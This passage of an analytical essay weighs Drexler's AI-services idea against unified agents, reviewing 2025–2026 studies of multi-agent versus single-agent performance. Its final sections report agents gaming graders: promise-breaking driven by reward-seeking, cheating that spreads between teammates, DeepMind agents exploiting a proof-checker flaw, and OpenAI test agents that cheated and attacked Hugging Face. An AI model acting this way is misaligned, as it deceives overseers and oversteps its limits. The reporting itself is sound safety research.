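*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, from Princeton University, makes a more ambitious case for specialists. Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) propose "societies" of small language models, each trained to superhuman ability in one domain. A small general model would split a question about a new drug, for example, between a legal model and a biochemical model, which would then reconcile their findings. Developers could replace one specialist without retraining the others. The researchers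 expect such societies to approach the breadth of AGI asymptotically, which would make a single giant model redundant. Drexler also used the word "asymptotically" for automated research and made a similar argument about unified agents, but Belova and colleagues trace their idea to Marvin Minsky's description of the mind as a society of small agents.

They give two main reasons. Large models use a great deal of energy every time they answer, while a society would activate only the few small models it needed. They also argue that large models reason deeply only in fields such as mathematics and programming, which already have precise systems of concepts. They would build comparable systems for other fields, such as graphs of medical facts and their relations, and generate training material from those.

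The energy argument is strong for routine questions, but the argument about depth is less secure. One of the specialized systems that Belova and colleagues cite is AlphaGeometry, which solved olympiad geometry problems using a formal language made for geometry. In 2025 general language models from Google and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard across the whole mathematical olympiad, working in ordinary language. This shows a specialized system's lead disappearing, though it doesn't refute the researchers, because mathematics is the field where they concede that general models do well. Their proposal is still a plan, with methods for testing it.

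A 2025 LessWrong post, *RL-as-a-Service will outcompete AGI companies (and that's good)*, claims that specialized models will win in the market. Companies would take a language model, collect data on a customer's problem, build a benchmark, and use reinforcement learning to train the model until it performed well. The post calls this essentially a version of CAIS. This business model is also the nearest commercial counterpart to Drexler's service-development service, although people do much of the development.

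The post argues that this method has worked on dozens of benchmarks, whereas skill at mathematics has carried over to other fields only to a limited extent. A private dataset is also harder for competitors to copy than a clever training trick. A model trained on a well-defined task poses little danger on its own, so investors would steer the industry toward safer systems for their own reasons.

A commenter replied that specialized *data* doesn't imply specialized *models*. Write a(D) for a model's ability at some task after training on the data D. A specialist has a technical advantage only when

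a(task data + all other data) < a(task data),

that is, when learning other things makes the model worse at this one. Researchers call this negative transfer. The commenter thought that large language models hardly suffer from it. If so, the leading AI companies can buy the data, or the firm that collected it, and add the skill to their general model, which will do the task equally well and everything else better. Very small, cheap models might be an exception, though perhaps not for long if customers come to expect the quality of larger ones.

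The post's author answered that some knowledge is hard to buy. The author argued that general models already write good marketing copy and that the big companies will dominate programming, but that getting a robot to work in a particular factory takes years of adjustment, as self-driving cars did. A model might fill in a company's forms correctly 90% of the time, and raising that to 99% could be valuable enough to support a business. This is plausible, and it would mean that general models did most of the economy's work while specialists handled the tasks that need such adjustment.

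Another commenter objected that the world isn't divided into tasks in advance. If one robot is trained as a plumber and another as an electrician, neither may be able to help when a tap gives you an electric shock. Drexler proposed filling such gaps by training new services, but a general agent can try to solve the problem right away, which is faster for a problem that might come up only once. The same commenter noticed that AI research is also a task, so a customer of a good enough service could order an AGI, which Drexler had conceded in 2019.

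Drexler has continued to argue that intelligence doesn't have to come with an agent's motives. In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, a 2025 essay in his newsletter, he contrasts animals, which evolution selected for survival, with AI systems, which developers select for performing tasks. He argues that a drive to survive is therefore fundamental to animals but not to AI systems. This argument doesn't depend on how many models a system contains, so he can accept general models more easily. But it also means his case rests less on the system's structure, which engineers could most readily have checked.

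The opposite reading is that unified agents have arrived and happen to use tools. This reading has considerable support, since developers turned language models into agents, as Gwern had predicted, and one general model often fills every role that requires judgment. But it explains the systems' goals less well. Bostrom worried about an agent that had one objective of its own and kept it, whereas a typical orchestrator takes a new goal from each user and drops it when the work is done. How reliably it stays within that goal is a separate question. The critics were closer to right about the systems' competence, while Drexler better predicted what people would ask them to do.

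Since 2023 Drexler has counted a role as a service even if a general model plays it, and his opponents can call any program with a loop and a goal an agent, so the financial system can be called both a services economy and a unified agent. But the newer proposals are definite enough to yield different predictions about what would happen if somebody changed the system. If A were replaced with a much smaller general model and the strong specialists behind it were kept, Belova and colleagues would expect the results to hold up, because in their design A only has to split up questions and send them on. Someone who thinks the results depend mainly on A's general understanding would expect them to collapse.

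Tomašev and colleagues also suggest how to recognize a patchwork intelligence. The network must routinely solve tasks that none of its members can solve alone, over a wide enough range. In symbols,

tasks(network) ⊋ tasks(agent 1) ∪ … ∪ tasks(agent n).

The financial report shows that this needs one more condition, that each agent has all the tools when it works alone. Otherwise anyone could produce a patchwork intelligence by giving the calculator to one copy of a model and the search engine to another.

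A Google DeepMind experiment from the autumn of 2026 shows why the condition matters. Researchers put four agents, all running on Gemini 4 Argon, into the video game *Minecraft* and told them to defeat its final monster, without assigning roles. According to KultureGeek's *Des agents IA de Google ont fini Minecraft tout seuls*, the agents divided toolmaking, food gathering and shelter building among themselves, warned one another of dangers, and recovered equipment from teammates who had died. They won after 27 hours, 2,783 programs, 229 messages and 605 deaths. The experiment was a single game on the easy setting, and it could not determine how much cooperation added to what one agent would have achieved alone.

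## 2025 to 2026: Experiments comparing composed systems with single agents

The *Minecraft* experiment did not compare the team with a single agent, but several research groups made such comparisons on other tasks in 2025 and 2026. In their experiments, a team is a composed system of language-model agents that exchange messages, and a single agent is one model working in one loop, often with tools. The single agent is a limited version of the unified agent in the 2019 debate, because it stops after one assigned task.

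### What the extra tokens buy

The best-known result in favour of teams of agents comes from Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), which describes the Research feature of Claude, the assistant the company sells. A lead agent plans the work and starts three to five subagents, which search in parallel and return only what they found. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, the team beat Opus 4 working alone by 90.2% on an internal test. One task was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided up the work and succeeded, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

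The 90.2% is a relative figure, so a rise from 30% to 57% would be an improvement of about 90%. The team also used more tokens. In Anthropic's data, agents use about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly 4 times as many as one agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic concludes that teams work mainly because they help use enough tokens on the problem. The result is therefore weak evidence that dividing the work itself improves performance.

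An example with invented numbers shows how a larger budget can change the verdict. Suppose there are 100 programming tasks. On any one try, a single agent is certain to solve 50 of them, certain to fail 20, and has a one-in-three chance on each of the other 30, so it solves about 60. A try takes 20,000 tokens. A team solves 75 tasks but uses 160,000 tokens on each, which would pay for eight tries by the single agent. If automatic tests can recognize a correct program, the single agent will solve

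50 + 30 × (1 − (2/3)⁸) ≈ 79.

Without such tests, the agent could submit the most common answer among its tries. If its wrong tries all make the same mistake, it will usually submit that wrong answer on the 30 uncertain tasks. For simplicity, this example assumes that the team solves 75 tasks with or without the tests.

| System (invented numbers) | Tokens per task | Tasks solved out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
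| One agent, one try | 20,000 | 60 |
| Team | 160,000 | 75 |
| One agent, up to eight tries, tests pick the answer | At most 160,000 | About 79 |
| One agent, eight tries, majority vote | 160,000 | About 55 |

The team easily beats a single agent that gets one try. It loses narrowly when tests are available and wins by an even larger margin when they are not. Even when both have the same budget, the result depends on how well the single agent spends the money.

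In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single agents and teams of agents the same number of thinking tokens, which a model uses to reason before it answers. They tested four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, and five kinds of team, such as a chain of workers and a pair of debaters, on questions that required several linked facts. With a limit of 1,000 thinking tokens, the single agent answered 41.8% of questions correctly on average, and the best kind of team answered 38.8%. With 10,000, the two were nearly equal, at 42.6% and 42.3%. Teams did better only at 100 tokens, which was too few for useful reasoning.

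The systems didn't always reach these limits. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, wrote about twice as much visible reasoning in the chain of workers as it did alone. The extra reasoning should have helped the chain, but the chain still did worse than the single agent.

Tran and Kiela also explain why a single agent should have an advantage. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single agent can read, and M the messages that team members write from C. A theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality, says that

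I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A summary can't contain more information about the answer than the text it summarizes. But the theorem describes an ideal reader, and real models overlook things in long or confusing texts. Tran and Kiela tested this by replacing some of the text with random tokens. The single agent did better with 30% replaced, and the chain of workers did clearly better with 70% replaced. Adding irrelevant sentences narrowed the single agent's lead without reversing it.

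Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reanalysed nine published studies with 516 team configurations. Teams beat a single direct answer in 123 of the comparisons that could also be checked against a set of independent answers combined without discussion, usually by majority vote. In 53 of those 123, the team did not beat the combined answers. On average, teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower than baselines that combined independent answers or matched the team on some resource. The gap was only 1.2 points where a study had enforced a common limit on some resource. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, and Tran and Kiela's was among the nine, so the average is neither independent confirmation nor an estimate of how often teams help in practice.

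### Tasks that divide well and tasks that don't

The broadest experiment suggests that the kind of task matters more than the number of agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, comparing a single agent with four kinds of team: one with an orchestrator, one whose members debated as equals, a hybrid of the two, and one whose members worked independently. The expanded version of the study covers 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark.

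| Benchmark | Type of work | One agent | Best kind of team | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Junior analyst's tasks | 34.9% | 63.1%, orchestrator | +81% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information across websites | 31.8% | 34.7%, debate | +9% |
| WorkBench | Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | 66.4%, debate | +6% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0%, independent | +2% |
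| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | 52.2% | 51.1%, hybrid | −2% |
| PlanCraft | Planning in *Minecraft* | 56.8% | 34.6%, hybrid | −39% |

Picking the best of four team designs after seeing the results biases the comparison in the teams' favor. The one-point differences in software repair and command-line work also mean little, because each combination attempted only 20 tasks there. The differences in finance and *Minecraft* planning are too large to dismiss on these grounds.

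In the finance tasks, one agent could look into regulation and news while another read company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. None had to wait for the others, and the orchestrator combined their findings. Drexler had this kind of division in mind when he compared AI services to the specialists in a company.

In *Minecraft* planning, by contrast, a single agent made a diorite wall by looking up the recipe, moving six blocks into the right places and crafting the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, so only the third agent did necessary work. Each action in such a task changes which actions are possible next, so agents can do little in parallel and every message between them adds work.

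Kim and colleagues describe the budgets as matched, at an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial, but some of their other measurements are inconsistent with this. Teams with an orchestrator took 27.7 turns on average, compared with 7.2 for a single agent. Overall success rates were almost equal, at 46.3% and 46.6%, yet the single agent achieved about three times as many successes per token, which implies that the teams used about three times as many tokens. Some of the gain in finance may therefore have come from extra computation. The loss in *Minecraft* planning is more convincing because the teams did worse despite the extra computation.

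A team is also useful when a task requires a lot of reading. Suppose ten subagents each read 150,000 tokens and return 2,000-token summaries. Together they read 1.5 million tokens, but the lead agent reads only the 20,000 tokens of summaries. Anthropic's lead agent had to save its plan separately because the system would cut off its context after 200,000 tokens. A single agent could read the 1.5 million tokens in stages and take notes, but it would take longer, and its notes could lose details, as subagents' summaries can.

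Long chains of steps do not always favour a single agent. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) cites a system by Meyerson and colleagues that completed a task of a million steps without an error by giving each step to a fresh agent. The paper's own model balances two costs. An agent that has already read a great deal is more likely to make a mistake, while a handoff to a fresh agent may lose information. If ε(c) is the chance of a mistake with c units of text in view, and h the expected loss from a handoff, it is worth handing over the next m steps when

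Σ [ε(c + j) − ε(j)] > h, summed over j = 1, …, m.

For example, if the fresh agent's chance of a mistake is 0.2 percentage points lower at every step and the handoff loses 3 points, the fresh agent makes up that loss after 15 steps. The loss h is small when the next agent needs only a short, complete description of the current state, and large when it needs to know why earlier agents made their choices. This helps explain why a million-step task can be easy to divide, while Ngo's critique, which depended on an overall impression, was not.

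### How errors and lost context spread

Information can go missing as soon as the orchestrator assigns the work. Anthropic's lead agent at first gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then investigated the 2021 automotive chip crisis, while two others both studied 2025 supply chains. Anthropic improved this by having the lead agent specify each task's objective, output format, suitable sources and limits. These instructions resemble the specifications that Drexler's services would need.

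Composed systems can also lose results when agents report back. *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes three solvers working on a competition mathematics problem. One solver found the correct answer, 55, but a summarizer reported only that the three results disagreed. The next round therefore started without the argument for 55, and the same solver changed its answer to 28. A single agent would still have had its earlier work in its context, provided it fitted within the model's limit. In another example, the team lost no information, but its analyst and tester raised so many unlikely cases that the programmer failed a task that had been manageable.

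How far a mistake travels depends on what each component does with it. Suppose that every agent in a chain multiplies an incoming error by g. After m agents, an error of size e has become

e × gᵐ.

If g is 1.2, a chain of ten agents multiplies the error by about six. If each agent checks its input well enough to bring g down to 0.8, only about a tenth of the error remains. Real errors rarely grow or shrink this regularly, but the formula shows why checking is most valuable before a long chain or an important decision.

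Kim and colleagues found that an orchestrator provided some checking. Agents working alone left out context they needed in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases, compared with 8.3% for teams with an orchestrator. Misunderstandings between agents caused further failures, in 1.8% of cases with an orchestrator and 12.4% in the complicated hybrid design. The study also reports that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, but this figure estimates the extra work that coordination failures caused. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents.

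Agents that discuss a problem as equals may also agree before they have shared what they know. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with 200 problems in which five agents had to choose one of four candidates. All five saw the same four criteria, which favoured a wrong candidate. Each also saw two of six further criteria, which together favoured the right one. A single copy of the model with all the evidence chose correctly 92.5% of the time and used 777 tokens. The team was right 18.2% of the time, worse than guessing, and used 23,604 tokens.

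All five agents mentioned all of their unique information in only 6% of the problems. When an agent and the other four all preferred the wrong candidate, the agent changed its preference only 4.4% of the time. This rose to 63% when the researcher replaced the other agents' messages with messages about different problems.

The model was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which is small and old, so better models may share evidence more reliably. The result still matters for CAIS because Drexler wanted designers to limit what each component knows, and that safeguard reduces performance if the components fail to pass on what the others need.

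Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, found similar behaviour in 3,211 failed runs across medicine, programming, finance and other fields. Many failures appeared only after agents had read one another's first answers. Teams settled on an answer too early or dropped a correct minority view, and often did not recover. Because the researchers collected only failures, their counts can't show how often discussion corrected a wrong answer.

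The most widely cited catalogue of such problems is *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, by Cemri and colleagues (2025). According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), they studied seven popular frameworks on more than 200 tasks and identified 14 kinds of failure. About 42% of the failures came from how developers specified or designed the system, and 37% came from poor coordination between agents. Most of the rest occurred when a system checked its work or decided to stop. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) reports that their annotated collection contains more than 1,600 runs. A single agent can also misread a vague specification or stop too early, so only the 37% from poor coordination is clearly due to using multiple agents.

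### Teams designed by people and by software

Many developers want software to choose the agents and their roles for each task. In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested six systems that do this, with models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They compared these systems with a single model that answered five times and took a majority vote. The single model generally did as well or better on hard science questions, software repair and web research, while the multi-agent systems cost up to ten times as much. The budgets do not need to match exactly to interpret this result, because the cheaper method generally did at least as well. The multi-agent systems did significantly better on very hard mathematics, but only with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

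The researchers found that many of the roles in the teams duplicated one another. Some teams were in effect only doing repeated sampling, but cost more to run.

Jwalapuram and colleagues then built a task that should suit a team. It supplied 30 days of share prices for several companies and a list of investors' trades, and asked which investor reached a given profit first or last. Each investor's position could be worked out separately. The automatic teams still lost to the vote, but a team designed by the researchers did better. One agent turned the question into a structured plan, and ordinary Python code sent the retrieval and calculation for each investor to other agents and compared the results. This design had the best balance of accuracy and cost except with GPT-4o, whose weaker reasoning limited its performance.

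This is the most favourable evidence here for Drexler's view of engineering. People specified bounded jobs with definite inputs and outputs, and the composed system did better than the single agent. But the researchers had designed the task to be divisible, and some of the advantage may come from using exact code for the final comparison.

The failure of the automatic designs is less encouraging for CAIS, since its generality depends on a service that creates services. The failure also does not refute Ngo, who expected training to find better roles than people could specify. He meant training the parts together with their roles, whereas these systems mostly rearranged models that were already trained.

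### A theoretical argument for specialists

In May 2026, Liao, Li and colleagues made the strongest theoretical claim for composed systems. *Position* argues that a coordinated system of specialists is a more promising route to AGI than scaling up one model. It claims that the system's advantage in data and parameters grows exponentially, and offers mathematical arguments but no experiments.

They begin with what they call the Average Trap. A model's behaviour depends on its parameters θ. Suppose task k makes up a share αₖ of all tasks, and the parameters θₖ* are the best for it. One model must use the same θ for everything. Compared with a separate specialist for each task, it pays a penalty of roughly

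Σ (αₖ/2) (θ − θₖ*)ᵀ Hₖ (θ − θₖ*),

where Hₖ describes how quickly results on task k get worse as θ moves away from θₖ*. The penalty is positive whenever different tasks require different parameters.

This argument assumes that the loss for each task has a single best point in the region considered. Large neural networks usually have many settings that do equally well on a task, and one setting may do well on every task. Later in the paper, Liao and colleagues assume models large enough to fit all their training data perfectly. One model that large could fit the data for every task at once, which would remove the penalty on those data.

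Their second argument is that specialists can need less data than one general model. Let D be the number of dimensions in which inputs vary across all tasks, and d the largest number that any one task needs. To reduce the error to ε, one general model needs a number of examples proportional to ε^(−D), while K specialists need a number proportional to K^d × ε^(−d). With invented values of D = 20, d = 5, K = 10 and ε = 0.1, the general model needs 10²⁰ examples and the specialists need 10¹⁰, ignoring constant factors.

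In the comparison, the specialists get information that the general model does not. The paper assumes that each real task occupies a small, low-dimensional region, and that a router can recognize which region an input belongs to. A general model could also learn to recognize the region, and would then have the same five-dimensional problems to solve as the specialists.

The main proof also assumes that tasks have nothing in common. Liao and colleagues relax this in an appendix by letting γ be the share of a task's dimensions that all tasks have in common. The specialists' data requirement, divided by the general model's, then becomes proportional to

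K^d × ε^((1 − γ)(D − d)).

They conclude that the advantage remains unless the overlap is complete. That is true as ε approaches zero, but not at every practical level of error. With the numbers above, the ratio reaches 1 when γ is two thirds, and beyond that the general model needs less data. Ngo and Barnett had both argued that tasks share a large part of the abilities they require. If so, the overlap could easily be large enough to remove the advantage.

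A catalogue as large as the one Drexler imagined would also be hard to search. For a router based on a neural network, the paper's bound on the rate of wrong assignments is proportional to √(K/N), where K is the number of specialists and N is the number of training examples. Four times as many specialists would double the bound unless the training data also grew. With a million specialists, keeping √(K/N) at 0.1 would take 100 million examples. A router based on decision trees scales better, but it may be too crude for tasks with complicated boundaries.

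Even if the argument for specialists is correct, the specialists could be parts of one large integrated system. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis of routing also fits a mixture-of-experts model, the design of the Google translation system that Drexler cited in 2019.

### One model in every role

Few of these experiments include the separately trained specialists that Liao and colleagues have in mind. In most, one base model serves as orchestrator, searcher and critic, with different instructions for each role. Such experiments compare ways of organizing a model's work, and provide much less evidence about whether an industry of specialized services could match a general model.

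Kim and colleagues tested teams that mixed strong and weak general models on BrowseComp-Plus. For all three companies' models, teams with a weak orchestrator and strong subagents did better than the reverse. With Anthropic's models, such a team scored 42%, compared with 32% when every agent was strong. Belova and colleagues would expect this pattern if the orchestrator only had to hand out questions. But OpenAI's and Google's models did worse when mixed under an orchestrator than when all the agents were strong. In a wider set of 13 combinations, mixed teams with an orchestrator scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams of strong models alone. The evidence is mixed and comes from general models on a single benchmark.

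Using models from different developers should make their mistakes less alike, which Drexler considered important for mutual checking, but this helps only if the group can tell which answer is right. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found that combining Llama with Alibaba's Qwen reduced the correlation between correct answers by 0.175 but improved the accuracy of a vote by only 0.3 percentage points.

The comparisons also mainly measure whether a system finishes its task and how much that costs, so they can't settle the dispute over Drexler's recommendation, which rested largely on safety.

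### Whether better models make teams unnecessary

In 2019 Shah predicted that structured systems would lead on a task until models became powerful enough for an integrated system to overtake them. Gao and colleagues provide some of the clearest evidence of a trend in that direction. They repeated tests that earlier papers had run with teams built on ChatGPT, this time using the stronger Gemini 2.0 Flash. The table also shows the share of the single agent's errors that the team eliminated, because a team can add only a few points when the single agent already scores above 90%.

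| Test | ChatGPT: one agent → team | Errors eliminated | Gemini 2.0 Flash: one agent → team | Errors eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, programming | 67.0% → 87.7% | 63% | 90.2% → 93.2% | 31% |
| MBPP, programming | 52.2% → 68.2% | 33% | 79.6% → 80.8% | 6% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 77% → 85% | 35% | 93.8% → 94.6% | 13% |

The benefit shrank on both measures, so the limited room for improvement does not fully explain the decline. However, the older figures come from other researchers' experiments, and neither set compares systems with equal budgets. On harder competition mathematics, the team still did better than the single agent, but it wrote 11 times as many tokens.

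*When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* (2026) cites four studies in which the gains from teams shrank as the underlying models improved. Tran and Kiela ran several generations of Gemini without a limit on thinking tokens. The single agent and the chain of workers both improved, but the single agent usually stayed slightly ahead, so the chain had no early advantage to lose.

Kim and colleagues went further and proposed a threshold. In their statistical model, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

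0.040 − 0.236z,

where z is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect becomes negative when the single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. The number is less solid than it looks. The first coefficient is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The second lost much of its certainty when the researchers allowed for having only six benchmarks, and they then treated it as a tendency. Their own results include exceptions. Debating teams gained slightly on office tasks, where the single agent already scored 63%, while teams with an orchestrator lost on command-line tasks, where it scored 34%.

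*Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that an elaborate multi-agent design brings no benefit when the underlying model is too weak. Jwalapuram and colleagues similarly saw gains from teams on very hard mathematics only with the two strongest models. They also found that GPT-5 with a simple vote reliably beat the most sophisticated teams built on GPT-4o, while using less than half as many tokens.

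Together, these results suggest that composed systems help most in a middle range, where a model can do the parts of a task but not yet the whole. Weaker models fail at the parts, and stronger ones can do the whole task as a single agent. As models improve, the range moves to harder tasks. Shah gave a similar account but did not mention the lower limit.

These experiments only partly match Shah's comparison, which was between methods of training. In most of them, the researchers take an already trained model and vary only how they use it. A closer test would train an integrated system and a structured one on the same task with the same resources.

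Developers often face a more immediate choice between organizing a team of agents and waiting for a better model. Anthropic found that replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget did. The strongest models that Kim and colleagues tested were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all released in 2025. Teams had their largest advantage in that study on finance tasks, and repeating those tasks with models from late 2026 would show whether the advantage remains.

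## 2025 to 2026: Whether these systems stay within their tasks

Drexler expected AI services to do only their tasks, and by 2026 researchers could check some of his reasons against capable agents. Almost all the evidence comes from general language models, which developers train by reinforcement learning on many kinds of task, so it tests his 2019 design only indirectly.

### Reward as a signal and as a target

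Drexler had argued that reward is only a training signal and that the finished system runs without it. He added that modern training pools the experience of many copies of a system, so it makes little sense to say that any one copy collects rewards of its own.

A finished system might still act on its beliefs about what would earn reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a joint project of OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization. They call the automated process that scores a model's work its grader. As long as the grader rewards the right things, a model that tries to satisfy it behaves exactly like one that does what its developers intend, so ordinary tests can't distinguish the two.

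The researchers therefore made two copies of a model and trained each on invented documents. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. The second copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The researchers kept all this out of the prompt, because a capable model might disbelieve it or realize that it was a test. Both copies then faced a coding task in which they had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the job. The two rates give a simple measure:

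G = P(breaks promise | grader rewards completion) − P(breaks promise | grader rewards honesty).

G is positive if the grader's preferences outweigh the leadership's, and negative if the leadership's outweigh the grader's.

The models were saved versions from a capability-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time under the first belief and 24% under the second, so G was 16 percentage points. For a late version, the rates were 87% and 9%, so G was 78 points. In 14 other coding tests, the documents described trivial style preferences, such as using double quotation marks. The grader's influence again tended to grow during training, though the amount varied by test. The balance between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed much less.

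These versions had no safety training, so they can't show how often the released model would break a promise. The results also don't contradict Drexler's literal claim, since Højmark and colleagues agree that a model can learn to earn high rewards without representing reward. But Drexler had treated the separation between training and use as a safeguard, and the late version still acted on its beliefs about the grader. This also affects another of his safeguards, the predictive models of human approval, because a planner that aims to satisfy its grader would look for any plan the approval model accepts, including bad plans accepted by mistake.

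### What varied training selects for

OpenAI trained o3 on many kinds of task, whereas each of Drexler's services would train for its own. Researchers have begun to study whether this difference matters, using ideas from evolutionary biology. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how a trait spreads in a population:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E[w Δz]/w̄.

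Here z is how strongly an attempt at a task shows the trait, w is the weight that training gives the attempt, and a bar marks an average. The first term is selection, which makes a trait more common if it accompanies success, even if the trait did nothing to cause the success. The second term covers changes in the trait itself from one round of training to the next.

For example, suppose that a model reasons about its grader in 20% of its attempts, and that 60% of those attempts succeed, compared with 40% of the rest. The overall success rate is 44%. If training weights attempts by their success, the share that reason about the grader rises to

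0.20 × 0.60 / 0.44 ≈ 27%.

The researchers trained a model on a single set of school mathematics problems and tracked several features of its internal activity. A feature's initial correlation with reward indicated which way it would move, though not how far. Narrow training therefore selects for traits, as broader training does, and the question is whether it selects for different ones.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from four organizations, develops Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers checked it on several models and training methods. The framework predicts that, for the same total computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

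A toy model in the online post *Physics of RL* helps to explain why. It divides a model's attempts into those that reason about how to earn reward and those that use skills specific to the task. Whichever kind scores better becomes more common, and both kinds improve with practice. Practice in one environment also helps somewhat in others. If there are N environments, and practice in one is worth a fraction c as much in each of the others, every environment benefits from practice worth

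1 + (N − 1)c.

Suppose c is 0.2 for reasoning about reward, because graders resemble one another, and 0.01 for task-specific skills. With 100 environments, reward-seeking attempts get about 21 units of practice and the others get about 2. With one environment, both get 1 unit, so reward-seeking has no advantage in practice. It can still take over there if it scores better from the start or improves much faster. In the toy model, the rarer reward-seeking is at first, the more varied the training must be for it to take over.

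These numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends on the assumption that reward-seeking transfers at least as well as task skills do. The post also acknowledges that its separation of the two kinds of skill is unrealistic. A commenter pointed out that arithmetic is useful in many environments too, so varied training should also favour harmless general abilities. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* adds that a model's dispositions before reinforcement learning affect the outcome, because behaviours that are already common get more practice and become more common.

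If the prediction is right, it supports Drexler's preference for training services separately. It gives less reassurance about the orchestrator, whose work is the most varied. The 2019 toy model by Hubinger and colleagues points to the same conclusion.

### How cheating spreads between agents

Drexler expected a system of many components to be safer because the components could check one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) examined what agents do when they see a teammate cheat. The 17 experiments each had a design and analysis fixed in advance. They used 20,111 agents across six commercial models, with most of the agents running on one small OpenAI model.

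Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct program would fail. Agents had instructions not to tailor their programs to the test, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams shared a record of their programs, in which an automatic check labelled any program that passed the visible tests as accepted. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

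The effect on a group is large. If five agents each cheat independently with a probability of 7%, all five will do so about twice in a million times. Suppose instead that any cheat is accepted and shown to the agents who were honest, and that each of these then copies it with a probability of 94%. The chance that all five end up cheating is

(0.07 + 0.93 × 0.94)⁵ − (0.93 × 0.94)⁵ ≈ 24%.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the programs of six neighbours. One agent in each network had instructions to cheat. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

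Other experiments in the series are more encouraging for Drexler. An AI reviewer running the same model as the workers approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But the rejected programs stayed in the record, and 34% of the agents that saw them cheated. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected work would stop this.

Drexler had also proposed restarting services from a saved copy so that they keep no memory between jobs. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted on one problem cheated on the next problem 70% of the time if they continued in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that hadn't seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate fell to 39%. Erasing memory removed most of the carry-over, but it can also erase information that a team needs.

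Google DeepMind saw cheating both spread and meet resistance when it asked 100 agents to prove 71 mathematical statements. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) reports that all the agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and were told not to cheat. One agent found a flaw in the proof checker that let it turn a hard problem into a trivial one. The system automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents learned the trick. According to the technology site tbreak, the agents had honestly solved 37 problems by then, and they used the trick to get through the other 34 in 27 minutes.

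The Next Web reported the share of cheaters in its headline, *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. About 24% of the agents instead inspected suspect proofs, warned others or filed complaints, but they failed because they had no way to reject a proof. In Drexler's picture, a single honest critic can expose a deception, but this achieves little unless somebody acts on the criticism. The researchers recommended giving agents attractive channels that people can monitor because, as The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?* explains, agents without legitimate channels may set up hidden ones.

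### Agents that exceeded their instructions

In the best-known case of 2026, OpenAI gave agents a bounded assignment, a test made up of cybersecurity problems, some of them impossible to solve. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents worked together to cheat on the tests and, in the process, attacked Hugging Face, the company whose website had supplied the specialist models for HuggingGPT. The agents delegated work to one another, and some accepted their own failure to help the group.

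Nobody had given these agents an open-ended goal, but they found ways around the limits on what they could use. The case is a practical example of Minsky's point about chess, that a small goal can give a system a reason to use very large means. It also shows that a limit is much easier to write down than to enforce against a system that is good at finding weaknesses in software.

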